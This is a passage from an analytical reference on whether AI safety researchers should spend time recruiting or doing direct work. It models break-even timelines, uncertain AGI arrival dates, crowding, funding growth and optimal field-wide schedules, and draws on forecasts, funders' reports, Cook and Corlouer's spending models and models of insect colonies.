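After three years, even the field with the low maximum is only about a tenth smaller than the unlimited one, but after 20 years it is one-seventeenth the size. Saturation also reduces the crowding discount, which disappears once the field stops growing, so the worst assumptions about saturation and crowding cannot both hold for long.

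Tomasik's series gives the same result. If the world ends after the fifth period rather than the 23rd, the movement's total is 28 without a head start and 51 with one, a gain of 82%. If only the number of supporters when AGI arrives matters, the gain is 71% if it arrives in the fifth period and zero if it arrives in the ninth or later. Tomasik therefore accepted that the original argument for haste may be roughly right if AGI comes soon and growth has not yet levelled off.

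A deadline can reverse some advice about how to grow. Cotton-Barratt's model places each person on two scales, awareness of the movement and inclination towards it. Publicity raises awareness, while advocacy improves inclination, usually for fewer people. The movement may eventually do all the useful work, win general acceptance, stay controversial or collapse. If it would reach the same size in any case, publicity is usually the better choice because it gets there sooner. If it is going to stay controversial, its final size depends on how people feel about it, and small changes in attitude can have a large effect. In one example, slightly lowering how favourable someone must be before joining raises the eventual membership from 72,000 to 107,000.

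In another example, a movement of 10,000 people is gaining ten a day and will stop growing at a million. A publicity opportunity would bring in 300 people immediately but put off 1% of everyone who might ever join. If the total includes the 20 years after the movement stops growing, taking the opportunity loses more than twice as much work as it adds. With a five-year deadline and steady growth, however, the 300 people add about 1,500 years of work, while having 1% fewer members throughout loses less than 1,000.

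Publicity stunts could set back a movement that wants AI laws in the next few years, because they can make enemies quickly. Cotton-Barratt notes that a small group without opponents may have more influence on policy than a larger one with vocal enemies.

Individual recruiters can face diminishing returns even on short timelines. Carey found it much easier to recruit close friends than other friends, and harder still to recruit friends of friends or anyone after leaving university. The people who did the most good because of Carey's efforts were among a few best friends from school and from a local discussion group. Later recruitment made less difference than Carey's own direct work. Carey advised some students to spend roughly one full-time month on recruiting and others roughly a year.

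The break-even formula can help a recruiter decide when to stop. Suppose she initially finds equals at a rate of one a year, and the rate halves every six months as she works through the people she knows. Her first full year brings in 0.54 recruits, close to the base case, but by the end of it she is finding only one every four years. She should stop when another month of recruiting is worth less than a month of research. Without crowding, that happens after about five months if three years remain at that point, after ten months if five years remain, and after 15 months if ten remain. An average multiplier of 0.5 can therefore justify starting to recruit but not continuing for another year.

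### Money that needs people

People who run AI safety organisations often say that they have more money than good people to spend it on, which is the opposite of crowding, and that they expect the gap to widen.

Funding for AI safety has grown. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the field's main funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. The entries add up to roughly $0.6 billion for 2025 and $1.9 billion for 2026, with some double counting and a few gaps. About half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving. Another $250 million comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

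Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that its commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025 and should exceed $1 billion in 2026. It made its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. It also says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its main constraint is its own shortage of staff time.

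More money for AI safety may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the November IPO price (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Many employees also plan to give, but cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Much of this will go to other causes, such as global health and animal welfare. Still, if the co-founders gave 1% of the pledged amount to AI safety each year, that alone would match Coefficient Giving's expected spending on it in 2026.

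Funding makes an extra researcher more valuable if it pays for things she needs, such as computing power and colleagues. Suppose the field's output is proportional to √(N·M), where N is the number of researchers and M is the money available each year. An extra researcher adds an amount proportional to √(M/N), the square root of the money per researcher. The crowding discount becomes half the difference between the growth rate of people and the growth rate of money. It disappears if both grow equally fast, and if money grows faster, later researchers are worth more than present ones.

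Like the size of the field, the current level of funding does not affect T*, because more funding also makes a year of direct work today more productive. Funding favours recruiting only to the extent that it is expected to rise. If money per researcher doubles while a recruit is training and then stays at that level, the base-case T* falls from 3.2 years to 2.5, and if it halves, T* rises to 4.3. The spring of 2027, when most Anthropic employees can first sell shares, is therefore more relevant to someone starting a training programme now than the billion dollars already committed.

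Money also brings people into the field without recruiters. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to offer higher salaries to compete for the best candidates. If that works, the field grows faster and becomes more crowded, and more of a programme's graduates would have joined the field without the programme.

The shortage is also uneven. In September, Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, which looks for founders of new safety organisations and can give some of them more than $200 million each. Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". A field-builder makes this easier by finding such a founder or a capable grantmaker, but not by adding applicants for junior jobs.

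The new money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported that Claude's estimate was 10% and said their own guess would have been higher. Chen suspects that major funders such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz depend heavily on AI investments, as the companies' employees and the OpenAI Foundation obviously do.

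Another commenter suggested that this might not matter, because money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. That is reasonable for urgent direct work but not for field-building. A crash would probably slow progress and delay transformative AI, so funding would fall in the scenario where recruits have the most time to bring in others. Recruits would also be looking for jobs just as the organisations that meant to hire them were losing their funding.

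## Recruiting when the arrival date is uncertain

The break-even timeline, T*, is calculated as if the arrival date of transformative AI were known. Nobody knows that date, and comparing the median of a forecast with T* can make recruiting look either better or worse than it is. The formulas and figures below are this reference's own calculations and use the base case unless stated otherwise.

The median arrival date can be a poor guide to whether to recruit. In the base case, a year of recruiting breaks even if AI is known to arrive in 3.2 years. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance of AI arriving in two years and a 40% chance of it arriving in 20. Recruiting is better even though the median is two years, because the recruits do about half a year of work in the early scenario and 4.3 years in the late one, an average of 2.0 years for the one year given up. Now suppose there is a 45%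 chance of arrival in one year and a 55% chance of arrival in four. Direct work is better even though the median is four years, because the recruits do no work in the first scenario and 1.3 years in the second, an average of only 0.7 years.

Whether recruiting is worthwhile depends on the average amount of work it yields across the possible arrival dates. The median date divides the probability in half but doesn't measure how much recruiting gains or loses on each side. A recruiter can lose at most the year she spent but can gain up to five years of work if the arrival is late, so a modest chance of a late date can make up for a large chance of an early one. The mean date can be late even when recruits would do little work on average. With a 90% chance of arrival in one year and a 10% chance of arrival in 200 years, the mean is almost 21 years, but the recruits do an average of half a year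 of work.

### A constant chance of arrival

The simplest distribution has a constant hazard rate, h, which is the chance per year that transformative AI arrives, given that it hasn't arrived yet. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after t years is e^(−ht), and the median arrival time is 0.693/h years.

A recruit's work at time t counts only if she is still in the field and AI has not arrived. Crowding also reduces its value by a factor of e^(−δt). Adding up her expected work from the end of training onwards, and multiplying by the number of recruits, gives

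m·e^(−(h+δ)L)/(a + δ + h)

Recruiting pays if this is more than the one year it cost, or

m·e^(−(h+δ)L) > a + δ + h

The possible arrival of AI therefore works like extra attrition, except that it can also strike while the recruits are training.

The base case breaks even when h is about 0.28, which means a 24% chance of arrival in any one year and a median arrival time of 2.5 years. With a crowding discount of 0.125, it breaks even when h is about 0.15, which means a median arrival time of 4.5 years. The table compares known and uncertain dates.

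| Median arrival | Chance of arrival in any one year | Work if the date is known | Expected work, constant hazard | Expected work with crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 29% | 0.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 3 years | 21% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5 years | 13% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 7% | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 3% | 4.3 | 3.6 | 1.6 |

Without crowding, uncertainty about the arrival date makes recruiting more valuable when the median is short, because AI might take longer, and less valuable when the median is long. It also lowers the break-even point for fast recruiters and raises it for slow ones. Someone with a multiplier of 1 breaks even if AI is known to be 2.1 years away, or if the date is uncertain with a median of 1.4 years. For someone with a multiplier of 0.15, uncertainty raises the break-even point from 12 years to a median of 16.

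Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive also affects whether undergraduates are worth recruiting. Thomas Woodside commented that recruiting them is pointless if AGI is five years away, which is true if the date is known and training takes five years. If five years is only the median estimate, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives after they finish training, and in those scenarios they work for an average of 2.1 years. Across all scenarios, the average is 1.05 years, so recruiting them just about breaks even.

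A correct decision will often look wrong afterwards. At the base-case break-even point, there is a 59% chance that AI arrives within 3.2 years, in which case the recruiter would have done better to stay in research. Ord similarly says, in the interview summarised as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, that people dread having spent years on a project that AI makes obsolete, but that feeling foolish later doesn't show that they chose badly.

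### What forecasters expected in late 2026

Forecasts in 2026 differ by more than two decades. In a July interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, gave a median of the end of 2028 for full automation of AI research and development. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

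About 1,900 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus give a median date of November 2030 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) is at the late end of the range. Its median in spring 2026 was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). The panel was forecasting AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost.

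The next table treats each median as if it came from a constant hazard and counts the years from December 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Median | Expected work from a year of recruiting | With crowding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in Rodriguez and Cox | Full automation of AI research | End of 2028 (2.1 years) | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 (3.9 years) | 1.5 | 0.9 |
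| Ord, in *Broad Timelines* | Transformative AI | 2038 (about 12 years) | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Expert panel, in Lee | AI better than most experts at most tasks | 2050 (about 24 years) | 3.8 | 1.7 |

The forecasts differ partly because they use different milestones. A safety researcher should probably use one of the earlier ones, because her work loses its value once AI can do the research, even if the rest of the economy takes years to change. In the discussion under *Broad Timelines*, a commenter complained that Ord's threshold was too vague to measure. Ord replied that he wanted to forecast the date by which people need to have had their impact, and that with a measurable milestone he would still have to work out how it relates to that date. But Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, which will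 make it hard to tell next year whether the prediction came true.

Recent experience favours the earlier forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters underestimated it most, experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is a reason to give the panel's forecast of 2050 less weight, though forecasters who misjudged 18 months of benchmarks could still be right that the last steps will take decades.

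The early forecasts also change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. If that milestone is the deadline, his median went from above the 2.5-year threshold to below it in less time than it takes to set up a training programme.

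#### Hazards that fall

Most forecasters do not think the hazard is constant. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the same group's August forecast (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), Halstead gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. That implies a hazard of about 0.27 a year until 2030 and 0.14 for the five years after. If the later rate continues, a year of recruiting yields 1.3 years of work, compared with 1.0 if the earlier rate lasted forever. With crowding it yields about 0.75, so Halstead's numbers alone are not enough to settle the question.

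The hazard falls over time because people are unsure what AI still lacks. If current methods are enough, transformative AI should come soon, so each year without it makes it more likely that something is missing. Ord thinks that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, further conceptual breakthroughs may be needed.

Someone unsure which of two hazard estimates is right should therefore average the yields they imply rather than the hazards. If hazards of 0.5 and 0.05 are equally likely, recruiting yields an average of 1.8 years of work. Using the average hazard of 0.275 instead gives 1.0, which makes a fairly clear case for recruiting look evenly balanced.

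The AI Futures Project forecasts also assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown. A recruiter needs to include the chance of one. Kokotajlo's team has proposed a deal between the US and China, called Plan A, under which AI better than top experts at everything would arrive only in the mid-2030s. The team puts the chance of this or something like it at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Suppose the chance is 20%, and that such AI arrives in nine years with the deal and in a median of one year without it. A year of recruiting then yields 0.8 years of work, compared with 0.3 if there were no chance of a deal, and more than two thirds of the 0.8 comes from the slowdown scenario. This is still less than the year spent recruiting.

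### When distant dates take over

The calculations so far assume that recruits never recruit anyone. If they spend a share s = 0.4 of their time recruiting, their line grows at the net rate r = 0.1, and the expected work without crowding is

m(1 − s)·e^(−hL)/(h − r)

This is valid only if h is greater than r. The chance that AI still hasn't arrived shrinks at the rate h, while the line of recruits grows at the rate r. If r is larger, each year adds more to the expectation than the year before, and the total grows without limit. In the base case, this happens when the hazard is below 0.1, which means a median arrival time of more than about seven years.

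Distant arrival dates account for much of the result well before that point. With a median of five years, the formula gives 6.8 years of work. About 45% of this comes from scenarios in which AI takes more than 30 years to arrive, which have a combined probability of 1.6%. A fifth of the total comes from scenarios in which it takes more than 50 years, which have a combined probability of 0.1%.

Scenarios in which AI arrives late can even affect the break-even point. Compounding raised T* from 3.2 to 3.9 years when the arrival date was known, but it lowers the break-even median from 2.5 to 2.2 years when the hazard is constant. With a median of 2.2 years, the chance that AI takes more than ten years is only 4%, but those scenarios supply about a third of the expected work.

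The value of recruiting can be infinite in the model even when timelines are short. *Broad Timelines* reports that Kokotajlo's distribution in March had a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It also put 24% on dates after January 2037 and about 10% on dates more than 25 years away. Between those two points the hazard averages about 0.06, which is below r. If the hazard never rises again, a year of recruiting has infinite value under both Kokotajlo's distribution and Ord's, although their medians are eight years apart.

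A result that ignores such a difference in beliefs reflects the model more than it reflects recruiting. At 10% growth, the line started by one year of recruiting would outnumber the world's present population after about 235 years. Someone with a constant hazard and a median of ten years thinks there is less than a one in ten million chance that AI will take that long, yet the formula makes those scenarios worth infinitely more than all the earlier ones combined. A real line stops growing long before then because the field saturates. Crowding also makes the value finite if δ + h is greater than r, which is always true with a crowding discount of 0.125.

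One way to see how much the distant future matters is to ignore all work after a chosen year. The figures leave out crowding.

| Median arrival | Recruits never recruit | Compounding, first 20 years only | Compounding, first 30 years only | Compounding, no cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.2 years | 1.7 years | 1.8 years | 1.8 years |
| 5 years | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| 10 years | 2.8 | 7.2 | 13 | no limit |
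| 20 years | 3.6 | 11 | 25 | no limit |

The cut-off hardly matters if the median arrival time is three years, but if the median is ten, moving the cut-off from 20 years to 30 nearly doubles the answer, and nobody knows where to set it. But someone choosing how to spend next year often needs only the column without compounding, since recruiting already beats direct work there.

### Ord's case for slower projects

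In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord advises having broad timelines rather than short or long ones. Informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of dates, and many of them have wide distributions themselves. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI runs from three to 100 years.

Ord applies this to writing a book, which takes about five years to have a real impact. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain to arrive later. When Ord began his earlier book on existential risk, *The Precipice*, he worried that AGI might be too close. The book came out in time, and many people working on the biggest risks have told him that reading it inspired them to do so.

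Recruiting loses more of its value than the book does, because recruits have to keep working to be useful. If AI never arrived, a year of recruiting in the base case would yield five years of work. With a distribution of arrival dates that fits Ord's published figures, it would yield 3.3 years, about two thirds as much.

Ord adds that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, which makes direct work now more valuable, and he thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of arriving too late. The recruitment formula accounts for neglect through the crowding discount. The base case supports him, since crowding alone cuts the yield from 5.0 years to 2.0, a larger loss than his timelines cause. Together they reduce it to 1.6 years, so even on his dates recruiting still beats direct work, but by a much smaller margin than the timelines alone suggest.

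Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time after allowing for AI timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the second best. A project that keeps 80% of its value stays ahead if it was originally more than 1.25 times as good as the alternative. In the July interview, he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, in which case it would need to have been more than twice as good.

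That is a reasonable defence of an exceptional project, such as founding a new field, but a weaker defence of ordinary recruiting. Ord's examples in the interview have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. When crowding is included, an average recruiter in the base case never reaches twice the value of direct work, however late AI arrives.

Long timelines may also make recruiting harder. Ord expects some people to dismiss the field if 2027 passes without transformative AI, because many took *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. If a recruiter's main argument is that AI will arrive in 2027, her multiplier could fall in the scenarios where recruits have the most time to work. Ord suggests instead telling the general public that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040.

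### How likely a scenario is and how much one can change in it

So far a year of safety work has counted equally whenever AI arrives, apart from crowding. But AI might be more dangerous if it arrives early, and a good researcher could then make a larger difference. Forethought's note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* separates the probability of a scenario from its leverage, the impact someone can expect to have if it occurs. A scenario should influence a decision in proportion to its probability times its leverage. Someone who thinks AI will probably arrive in 2040 could still reasonably plan for 2029 if they could have much more impact if it arrived then.

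For work against AI takeover, leverage is the amount by which someone can reduce the risk, multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover. Forethought estimates that this value is 30–50% higher if AI research is fully automated by 2035 than if this happens by 2027, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. So a researcher who could cut the risk by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would have to cut it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points on the 2027 timeline to have more leverage there.

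Forethought thinks experienced people who can start immediately may well meet this condition, and concludes that work against takeover has the most leverage on timelines of 2 to 10 years. Direct work has the most leverage at the short end of that range, when there is little time to train anyone and skilled people are scarce. Funding has the most at the long end, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. These estimates are loose, and the note describes some of its inputs as "illegible guesses" and says that making them on a different day could have changed which timeline came out best.

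Their conclusion weakens the case for recruiting less than it may seem. Suppose there is a 30% chance of AI arriving in two years and a 70% chance of it arriving in ten. In the base case, recruiting yields an average of 2.2 years of work, and direct work is better only if a year of work matters almost nine times as much in the early scenario as in the late one. With crowding, a factor of 2.7 is enough. Forethought lists growing competition from other people and institutions as one reason why leverage is lower on long timelines, so applying both a crowding discount and a leverage factor risks counting that competition twice.

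The hazard rule can also account for leverage. If leverage falls at a constant yearly rate as the arrival date gets later, this affects the decision in the same way as adding that rate to h. Leverage that halves with every five years of delay adds 0.14 to h, which moves the break-even median from 2.5 years to about five.

One commenter under *Broad Timelines* argued that most people should focus on short timelines, but put only a 25% chance on full automation of AI research within 2.5 years and 50% within five. On those dates alone, recruiting is well ahead in the base case, returning 1.8 years of work for each year spent on it, so the commenter's case against it has to rest on leverage. The commenter argued that short timelines are riskier and more neglected, that they are easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer,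 while work aimed at long timelines is less useful if AI arrives soon. If these reasons make leverage halve every five years, recruiting and direct work come out about even, and if leverage falls more slowly, recruiting comes out ahead.

The adjustment can go the other way for recruits who will work on something other than preventing AI takeover. Forethought finds that other efforts to improve the future, such as preventing someone from using AI to stage a coup, probably have the most leverage on timelines of more than ten years. If leverage doubles with every ten years of delay, the break-even median falls to two years. A recruiter could therefore be right to train people to prevent coups but not AI takeover, even with the same timeline for both.

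## When a whole field should turn from growth to direct work

Researchers who apply a break-even rule to the same inputs get the same answer, so a whole field of similar researchers who followed it would all recruit at once. Cotton-Barratt thought it obvious that movement building cannot always be better than direct work, so the question for a whole field is when it stops being better. The calculations below use the base case and are this reference's own unless a source is named.

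### Recruiting until the last few years

Suppose a planner directs a field of N researchers and puts a share u of their time into field-building. Leaving out the training delay for a moment, the field grows at

dN/dt = (u·m − a)N

and does (1 − u)N years of direct work each year. The planner wants as much direct work as possible by a known deadline.

Optimal control, the mathematics of choosing a whole schedule of decisions, solves this by giving each researcher a shadow value, λ, which is the extra direct work the field will finish before the deadline if it has one more trained researcher now. At the deadline, λ is zero. With one year left, it is a little under 1, because the extra researcher can work for at most a year and might quit. With ten years left, it is much higher, because she can first recruit other people, who recruit others in turn.

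The shadow value lets the planner decide one year at a time. A year of direct work is worth 1. A year of field-building brings in m researchers who finish training L years later, when each is worth λ(t + L). The field should therefore build as long as

m·λ(t + L) > 1

In the base case, the field should keep building as long as someone who starts training now will be worth more than two years of direct work when she finishes. With constant returns, this comparison is the same for the thousandth researcher as for the first, so the whole field should do either field-building or direct work at any given time. Engineers call a schedule that switches from one extreme to the other "bang-bang" control.

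The jump from growth to direct work comes exactly T* before the deadline, which is 3.2 years in the base case. The longer threshold for compounding does not apply, because it assumes that recruits keep recruiting until the deadline, which a sensible planner would avoid. If everyone knew that transformative AI would arrive in November 2030, the current Metaculus median for general AI, the field should stop recruiting in about August 2027.

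The table gives the direct work done per researcher in the field today, assuming that nobody is in training at the start.

| Timeline | Direct work only | 40% recruiting throughout | Recruiting first, then direct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 5 years | 3.9 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| 10 years | 6.3 | 8.0 | 18 |
| 20 years | 8.6 | 26 | 290 |

The 20-year figure isn't credible. It requires almost 17 years of growth at about 32% a year in a field where everyone recruits and nobody does research for the recruits to learn from. In the more useful five-year row, the best possible schedule beats pure direct work by only about 15%, and devoting a steady 40% of effort to recruiting does worse than not recruiting at all. A field that expects AI in five years has little to gain from a perfect schedule and can easily lose by recruiting too long.

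Even with constant returns, people should switch to direct work at different times. A researcher whose work is worth twice as much as a typical recruit's should stop recruiting about five and a half years before the deadline, while one whose work is worth half as much can continue until about two years before it. Slower training also means a longer T*. A well-run field would therefore close its slowest programmes first and move its best researchers out of field-building early.

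Insect colonies face much the same problem. In species such as bumblebees, a colony lasts one season and leaves descendants only through the males and new queens it has raised by the end. Mitesser, Weissel and colleagues restate the classic model of these colonies in *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects* (2007). In this model, the best schedule is to raise only workers at first and then switch abruptly to raising only males and queens. When to switch depends on the length of the season, how productive workers are and how fast they die, which correspond to T, m and a here.

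Estimates for a sweat bee near Würzburg, Germany, are a season of 50 foraging days, 0.15 offspring per worker per day and 95% daily survival. With those numbers and no training delay, the formula for T* puts the switch about eight days before the season ends.

### Why an abrupt switch becomes a mix

Many real colonies raise workers and queens side by side for a while instead of switching abruptly. Biologists long explained this as a hedge against seasons of unpredictable length. Mitesser and colleagues tested this explanation by varying season length in their model. With moderate variation, the best strategy was still an abrupt switch, but an earlier one. Raising both at once was best only when the variation was extreme. The sweat bee's season seems to vary by 10% at most, which is too little to explain the overlap.

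The comparison with AI safety is loose, because a line of colonies has to survive every season, while the field faces one deadline. But a planner who maximises expected direct work with constant returns also has no reason to split people between growth and direct work. She might be unsure when to switch, but at any given moment one activity is better for everyone.

Diminishing returns do produce a mix. *Workers, sexuals, or both?* (Poitrineau, Mitesser and Poethke, 2009) showed that a colony does better to switch gradually from producing workers to producing sexuals if workers' efficiency falls enough as the colony grows. The paper predicts the same if something else limits the colony, such as how many eggs the queen can lay.

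In AI safety, growth and direct work probably both have diminishing returns. If we consider direct work first, and assume that a year's output is proportional to the square root of the number of people doing it, the first few researchers are so valuable that some people should always do direct work. Without a training delay, a field that starts with ten years left should have 2% of its people on direct work at first, 17% when five years remain and about half when three remain. Everyone should do direct work for the last 2.1 years.

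That is still a field made up almost entirely of recruiters in its early years. The mix changes much more if recruiting has diminishing returns, which seems likely given how few mentors and strong applicants there are. Suppose that, in a field of a given size, four times as many recruiters find only twice as many recruits, and that the average multiplier is 0.5 when a fifth of the field is recruiting. With constant returns to direct work, the best share to have recruiting is:

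| Years left | Constant returns to recruiting | Diminishing returns to recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 63% |
| 7 | 100% | 29% |
| 5 | 100% | 14% |
| 3 | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 0% | 1% |

The scale of the last column depends on the assumption about a fifth of the field, which is a guess, but the gradual decline does not depend on it. The next recruiter finds fewer people than the average one, so a field can have too many recruiters even while its programmes report good average results. Under the square-root assumption, the next recruiter finds half as many people as the average one.

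### Fields with no fixed end

The switching rule fails if the arrival date is unknown and the hazard is constant. The expected time remaining is then the same every year, so if building beats direct work today, the same will be true every year after. One more year of building always raises the expected total, but a field that builds forever does no direct work. In the base case, the rule fails this way whenever the median arrival time is more than 2.5 years away.

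*Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (Sempere, 2020), an unfinished draft, describes the same trap. Putting everyone into movement building for longer may always be better than stopping after n years, yet never stopping is worst of all. Philosophers call such cases "Satan's apple", after a puzzle in which each further slice of an apple is worth eating but eating all of it is a disaster. The draft cites their advice to pick a large finite number and stop there, but this doesn't help a field choose the number. In practice, diminishing returns remove the trap, because the first few direct workers become more valuable as the field grows without them.

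*A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, which Sempere developed with the economist Phil Trammell, includes diminishing returns. In the model, a movement can use its labour and money for direct work or recruiting, and it can also invest its money. Members leave at a steady rate. If the movement is patient enough, its membership eventually levels off, as do the shares of members who recruit and who do direct work. Spending keeps growing, and almost all of it eventually goes to one of the two activities.

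If money can replace people more easily in recruiting than in direct work, nearly all the spending goes to recruiting. Otherwise nearly all of it goes to direct work. The model's summary calls the first case "Ponzi-esque", but the term applies only to the spending, because a steady share of members still does direct work.

Little of this applies to a field that expects transformative AI soon. In the model, a movement is patient if its discount rate is below r − γη, where r is the return on investments, γ is the growth of labour productivity and η measures how quickly extra direct work loses value. The discount rate includes the yearly risk of catastrophe. If we treat the arrival of transformative AI the same way, its hazard rate is also part of the discount rate. With the 6% return in Sempere's draft, a constant hazard rate above 0.06 makes the movement impatient, so the result fails if the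 median time to transformative AI is less than about 11.5 years. The model also treats the risk of catastrophe as fixed, although an AI safety movement exists to lower it. The model's summary lists this as a gap.

### Cook and Corlouer's capacity model

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) comes closest to a published answer for AI safety. It presents two models, and the one in the appendix is about capacity, meaning "things that grow", such as skills, people, trust and some kinds of knowledge. A community can let its capacity grow or use some of it up on direct work, which the paper calls crunching. Crunching includes testing safety ideas on current AI systems and asking policymakers for favours.

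If K is the stock of capacity, x the rate of crunching and C the stock of useful direct work, then

dK/dt = r(t)·K − x

dC/dt = c(t)·x^0.3 − 0.5·C

Capacity grows at 40% a year at first, gradually slowing to 20%. The factor c(t) makes direct work less effective as other people compete for influence, until the same effort achieves half as much. The exponent of 0.3 means steeply diminishing returns, so crunching at a tenth of the rate still produces half as much work. Direct work decays at 0.5 a year, so it loses half its value in about 17 months.

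If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1/(1 + e^(−κ(C − σ)))

This is an S-shaped curve. A little direct work hardly helps, more helps a lot, and beyond some point extra work makes little difference. The constants κ and σ set how steep the curve is and where its middle lies. If a community used up half its capacity in one year and AGI arrived then, its chance of success would be 50% in the easy case, 25% in the medium case and 10% in the hard case. The best schedule maximises the chance of success averaged over possible arrival dates, with a discount of 2% a year for the risk of other disasters.

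If the median date for AGI is 2030, the community should use up 5–10% of its capacity each year. If the median date is 2040 or 2050, it should use up at most about 3% a year. In every case, this rate peaks after the most likely year for AGI.

These results strongly favour building, but four things limit how well they apply to the field today. One is that Cook and Corlouer published in October 2022, when 2030 was about eight years away. It is now four years away, so the 5–10% figure now applies to a median of about 2034, which is later than many current forecasts.

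The inputs were also Cook's quick guesses, which Corlouer did not necessarily endorse. Cook reported thinking about each for "at least five minutes", and sometimes no longer.

The distribution of AGI dates matters too. Cook and Corlouer fitted a log-normal curve, which starts at zero, so AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few months. With a median of 2040, the curve gives AGI about a 2% chance of arriving in the first two years, compared with 7% for a constant hazard with the same median. They acknowledge that putting more probability on the next few years would mean more direct work at the start.

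The last limit is that the model treats crunching as destroying capacity, as spending destroys savings. This is reasonable for a political favour, which a policymaker may grant only once, but a researcher who spends a year on experiments is still a researcher afterwards. The field loses only the growth she could have produced instead. At 40% growth, a field that uses up 5–10% of its capacity loses as much growth as one that has 12–25% of its people do direct work. At 20% growth, the equivalent is 25–50%. This conversion is rough, because a model of people rather than savings would have a different optimum, but it shows why the result doesn't imply that over 90% of the field should stay in recruitment.

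### Why their money model advised haste

The main model in the same work is about money, and it recommends spending much faster. A single funder starts with $4 billion for AI safety and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Unspent money grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. The chance of success is again S-shaped and now depends on the stocks of research and influence. The best average share of capital to spend each year until 2030 is roughly:

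| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3% a year. In the medium case, the best schedule did 39% better than spending a constant 4% a year if the median was 2030, and 15% better if it was 2040.

The S-shape explains why a harder problem calls for faster spending on a short timeline and slower spending on a long one. A funder with decades left can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but a funder with only eight years left can't, so it spends what it has. In the model, saving in case AGI arrives late is only occasionally the best choice when AGI is likely to arrive early.

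Three inputs account for much of the gap between the two models. First, capacity grows about twice as fast as money, so using it early gives up more growth. Second, research loses only 3% of its value a year, so a result from 2023 would still be nearly as useful in 2030, while direct work from 2023 would have lost almost all its value by then. Influence falls in between, with a half-life of 2.8 years. Third, both models use a 2030 median for AGI, but the capacity model has a 25% chance that it comes after 2040, compared with only about 12% in the money model, so waiting is worthwhile less often in the money model.

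"Spending" also means different things in the two models. In the money model, the stock of research includes skilled safety researchers, and Cook and Corlouer count community building as a form of influence. A grant to a training programme therefore counts as spending in the money model but as investment in the capacity model. A funder could follow both models by spending its money quickly on people and letting them build up their skills before they crunch.

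#### Objections and replies

Trammell reviewed the work and thought it largely on the right track for anyone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget. Someone who controls only part of it has to consider how other funders will respond, which turns the problem into a game-theoretic one that is much harder to solve. Cook replied that people working on AI risk share a goal and can be treated roughly as one actor. That may have been fair in 2022, when a few funders dominated, but it is less so now that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff have begun giving independently.

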